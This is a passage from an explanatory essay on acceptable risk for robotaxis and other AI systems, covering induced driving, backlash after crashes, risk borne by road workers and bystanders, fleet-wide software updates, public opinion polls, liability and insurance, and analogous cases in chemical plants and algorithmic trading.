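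Kalra compares early driverless cars to teenage drivers, who improve with experience. Koopman replies that teenagers are a small share of drivers and grow up within a few years, whereas a whole fleet might drive like 18-year-olds for much longer. Developers do learn from having cars on public roads, but updates can also make a car drive worse, as Waymo's did around school buses.

Safer cars may also be driven more miles. If cars are 10 per cent safer but cheap rides increase driving by 15 per cent, deaths rise by 3.5 per cent (0.9 × 1.15 = 1.035). The RAND model lets users include this effect. Mass Transit's *New poll shows what San Francisco residents really think about Waymo cars* cites studies by San Francisco County's transport authority that attributed two-thirds of the growth in traffic there between 2010 and 2016 to ride-hailing companies such as Uber.

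### Could one bad accident set everything back?

Kalra acknowledges that a backlash against even a fairly safe car could stop the industry and cause the most deaths. She therefore thinks the right threshold is probably between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. In her two scenarios, a backlash that delayed adoption by 20 years would eliminate most or all of the benefit of starting early.

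Cruise lost its California permits after one crash and its handling of the aftermath, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi service in 2024, but Waymo kept expanding. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* reports that Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, believes society would accept a death caused by a robotaxi if companies were open about safety. Dave Cortese, a California state senator, thinks Waymo is betting that it will be everywhere before a tragedy turns the public against it.

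### May some people's safety pay for others'?

Most people drive, ride and walk at different times, so a general fall in injuries usually benefits everyone. This is a good reason to accept a policy when nobody can tell in advance who will be hurt. That reason doesn't apply to the road workers in the invented city. Each worker's yearly risk of injury, on and off duty combined, rises from about 3 in 1,000 to 4.5 in 1,000, while everyone else's falls by half.

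In *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*, the philosopher Antti Kauppinen imagines three young men who race into the road in front of a truck. The driver can avoid them only by swerving into a man on the footpath. Kauppinen thinks she should not swerve, even though swerving would put fewer people at risk, because the three runners created the danger. He concludes that by default designers should place a higher chance of harm on a car's user than on an innocent outsider.

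The principle is plausible for someone who chooses to use a private car. It applies less clearly to a taxi passenger, who has little control over the risk, while the company that profits doesn't share the physical danger. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) observes that governments also accept some deaths in exchange for mobility whenever they set a speed limit. It proposes a *maximum acceptable risk* for each manoeuvre, which the car may exceed only if it has no other option. Such a limit would protect individuals directly, but only if the car estimated the risk correctly, which it can't do for a hazard it fails to recognise.

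### People who never agreed to take part

Volunteers in a drug trial sign a consent form and robotaxi passengers choose to get in, but a cyclist beside the car has not agreed to the risk. An independent board can stop a drug trial, whereas Cortese complains that local officials in California have no power to regulate the robotaxi service. The company gains customers and data from every mile. *Autonomous Vehicles Business Ethics and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic* (2020) doubts that firms will follow ethical limits that reduce their profits. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) criticises an industry definition of acceptable risk that seems to give developers "an outsized vote", although the definition also mentions legal and social criteria.

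Shared software makes testing on the road more dangerous because one fault can affect a whole fleet. Suppose an update gives each car a 1 in 10,000 chance per day of a serious crash. In a fleet of 100,000 cars, it would cause about 30 crashes if the company took three days to notice. A three-day trial on 1,000 cars would probably cause no crashes, so the company would miss the fault and release the update to the rest. A 30-day trial on those 1,000 cars would cause about three crashes and have a 95 per cent chance of revealing the fault. People in and near those cars would still bear the risk, but the company could reduce the number of crashes by testing the update in simulation first.

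Defenders of deployment reply that nobody consented to drunk or distracted human drivers either, and that deaths caused by a delay matter just as much when nobody can name the victims. This is a strong argument against waiting for perfection, but its force depends on how much driving the delay prevents. At Waymo's published rates and about four million miles a week, stopping the whole fleet for a week would lead to about 0.8 additional serious crashes if human drivers replaced every trip. Keeping the cars away from roadworks for that week would lead to a much smaller increase.

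### How much safety people demand

People generally want automated cars to be much safer than human drivers. Goodall describes a survey of 499 residents of Tianjin, China, in which half would accept 0.20 deaths per 100 million miles from human drivers but only 0.028 from automated ones, about a seventh as many. The researchers concluded that people would tolerate cars 75 to 80 per cent safer than humans and broadly accept cars 99 per cent safer. But the current risk figures they gave respondents were only about a quarter of the official US rates, which may have lowered the answers.

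In another survey Goodall reviews, 81 per cent of 504 participants rated themselves safer than the median driver, and two-thirds wanted a driverless car to be safer than they were. A car that had to match the best 1 per cent of drivers might never be allowed to crash, because many people never crash.

Recent polls show widespread unease, though less among people who have tried the cars:

- Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car* (2026) found 71 per cent of US adults uncomfortable with riding in one. Of those who had ridden in one, 40 per cent were very or extremely comfortable, compared with 5 per cent of those who had not.
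- A survey by Cox Automotive, a car-industry services company, found that 64 per cent of people who had never taken a robotaxi would want it to be "significantly safer" than a human driver, according to Marketplace's *Americans are warming up to the idea of autonomous vehicles, survey finds* (2026). Of those who had taken one, 83 per cent said the ride improved their opinion. Scripps News' *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns* adds that 55 per cent of Americans were open to using them.
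- In a San Francisco poll of 1,077 registered voters, 42 per cent called self-driving cars a good thing and 18 per cent reacted negatively, Mass Transit reports.
- A YouGov poll in eight countries found 43 per cent of people in Singapore comfortable with riding in one, but only 20 per cent in Britain, according to Auto Express' *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars*.

Riding in a driverless vehicle probably makes people more favourable to the technology, but people who already liked the idea were also more likely to take a ride. People also worry about jobs and inequality, which a lower crash rate would not address. More than 60 per cent of Britons in the YouGov poll expected harm to jobs. KPBS's *UCSD study reveals public remains skeptical about driverless vehicles* (2026) discusses US survey data in which about 85 per cent expected job losses, and better-educated people were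 more willing to ride but also more likely to expect greater inequality.

### Who pays for the injuries

Liability can move the cost of an injury from the victim to the company, which also gives the company a reason to prevent it. In the invented city, detours round roadworks cost $500,000 a year and prevent $1.5 million of harm, so a company that pays for every injury saves money by taking the detours. If injured workers win only one case in five, the detours save the company just $300,000 in compensation, and it has no financial reason to take them.

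A victim's chance of winning a lawsuit depends on what they have to prove. A *product liability* claim usually requires evidence of a defect, which may mean hiring experts to examine the software. Koopman and Widen would also let victims sue for *negligence*, and would hold the manufacturer responsible whenever its car does something that would be negligent in a human driver. A victim would then only need to show, for example, that the car ran a red light. The company could not defend itself with its cars' average safety record, since saving many lives does not excuse negligently causing a death.

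Some cases would remain difficult. Baron describes a cyclist who sued Waymo after a passenger opened a door into her path. She says the car had stopped in a no-stopping zone beside a bike lane, so the passenger and the company may share the blame.

Insurance provides money to compensate victims. Texas requires operators to certify that they carry at least the liability cover the law demands for their type of vehicle, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Poll*. British law goes further by requiring the insurer to pay the victim first. But insurers rely on claims being mostly independent, and a faulty update can produce hundreds at once, so they may limit their cover or charge more until a fleet has a track record. Compensation also comes after the injury, so it doesn't replace a road worker's say in whether to take the risk.

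### Plants and markets

The argument that delay leads to avoidable deaths seldom applies to an AI system that saves fuel or trades shares. The public benefits from less pollution and cheaper trading, but most of the gain goes to the owner. If an optimiser runs a chemical plant closer to its limits, the owner keeps the savings while the neighbours share the added risk of an explosion. Keeping risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) is a better standard here than matching the average human operator, because it requires the owner to consider what more could be done to protect the neighbours, such as installing a better shutdown system, which an owner who can afford the optimiser can usually afford too.

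In a market, a rule that no group may be made worse off would forbid ordinary trading, since one trader's profit is often another's loss. Regulators instead try to prevent disorderly markets, and they require firms to hold capital against their own losses. Knight Capital bore most of the cost of its faulty order-routing software. But if a firm with $50 million of capital sets off a crash that costs other investors $500 million, they can recover at most a tenth of their losses from the firm, even if they can prove its algorithm was to blame. Limits on the size of the firm's positions therefore protect them better than the right to sue.
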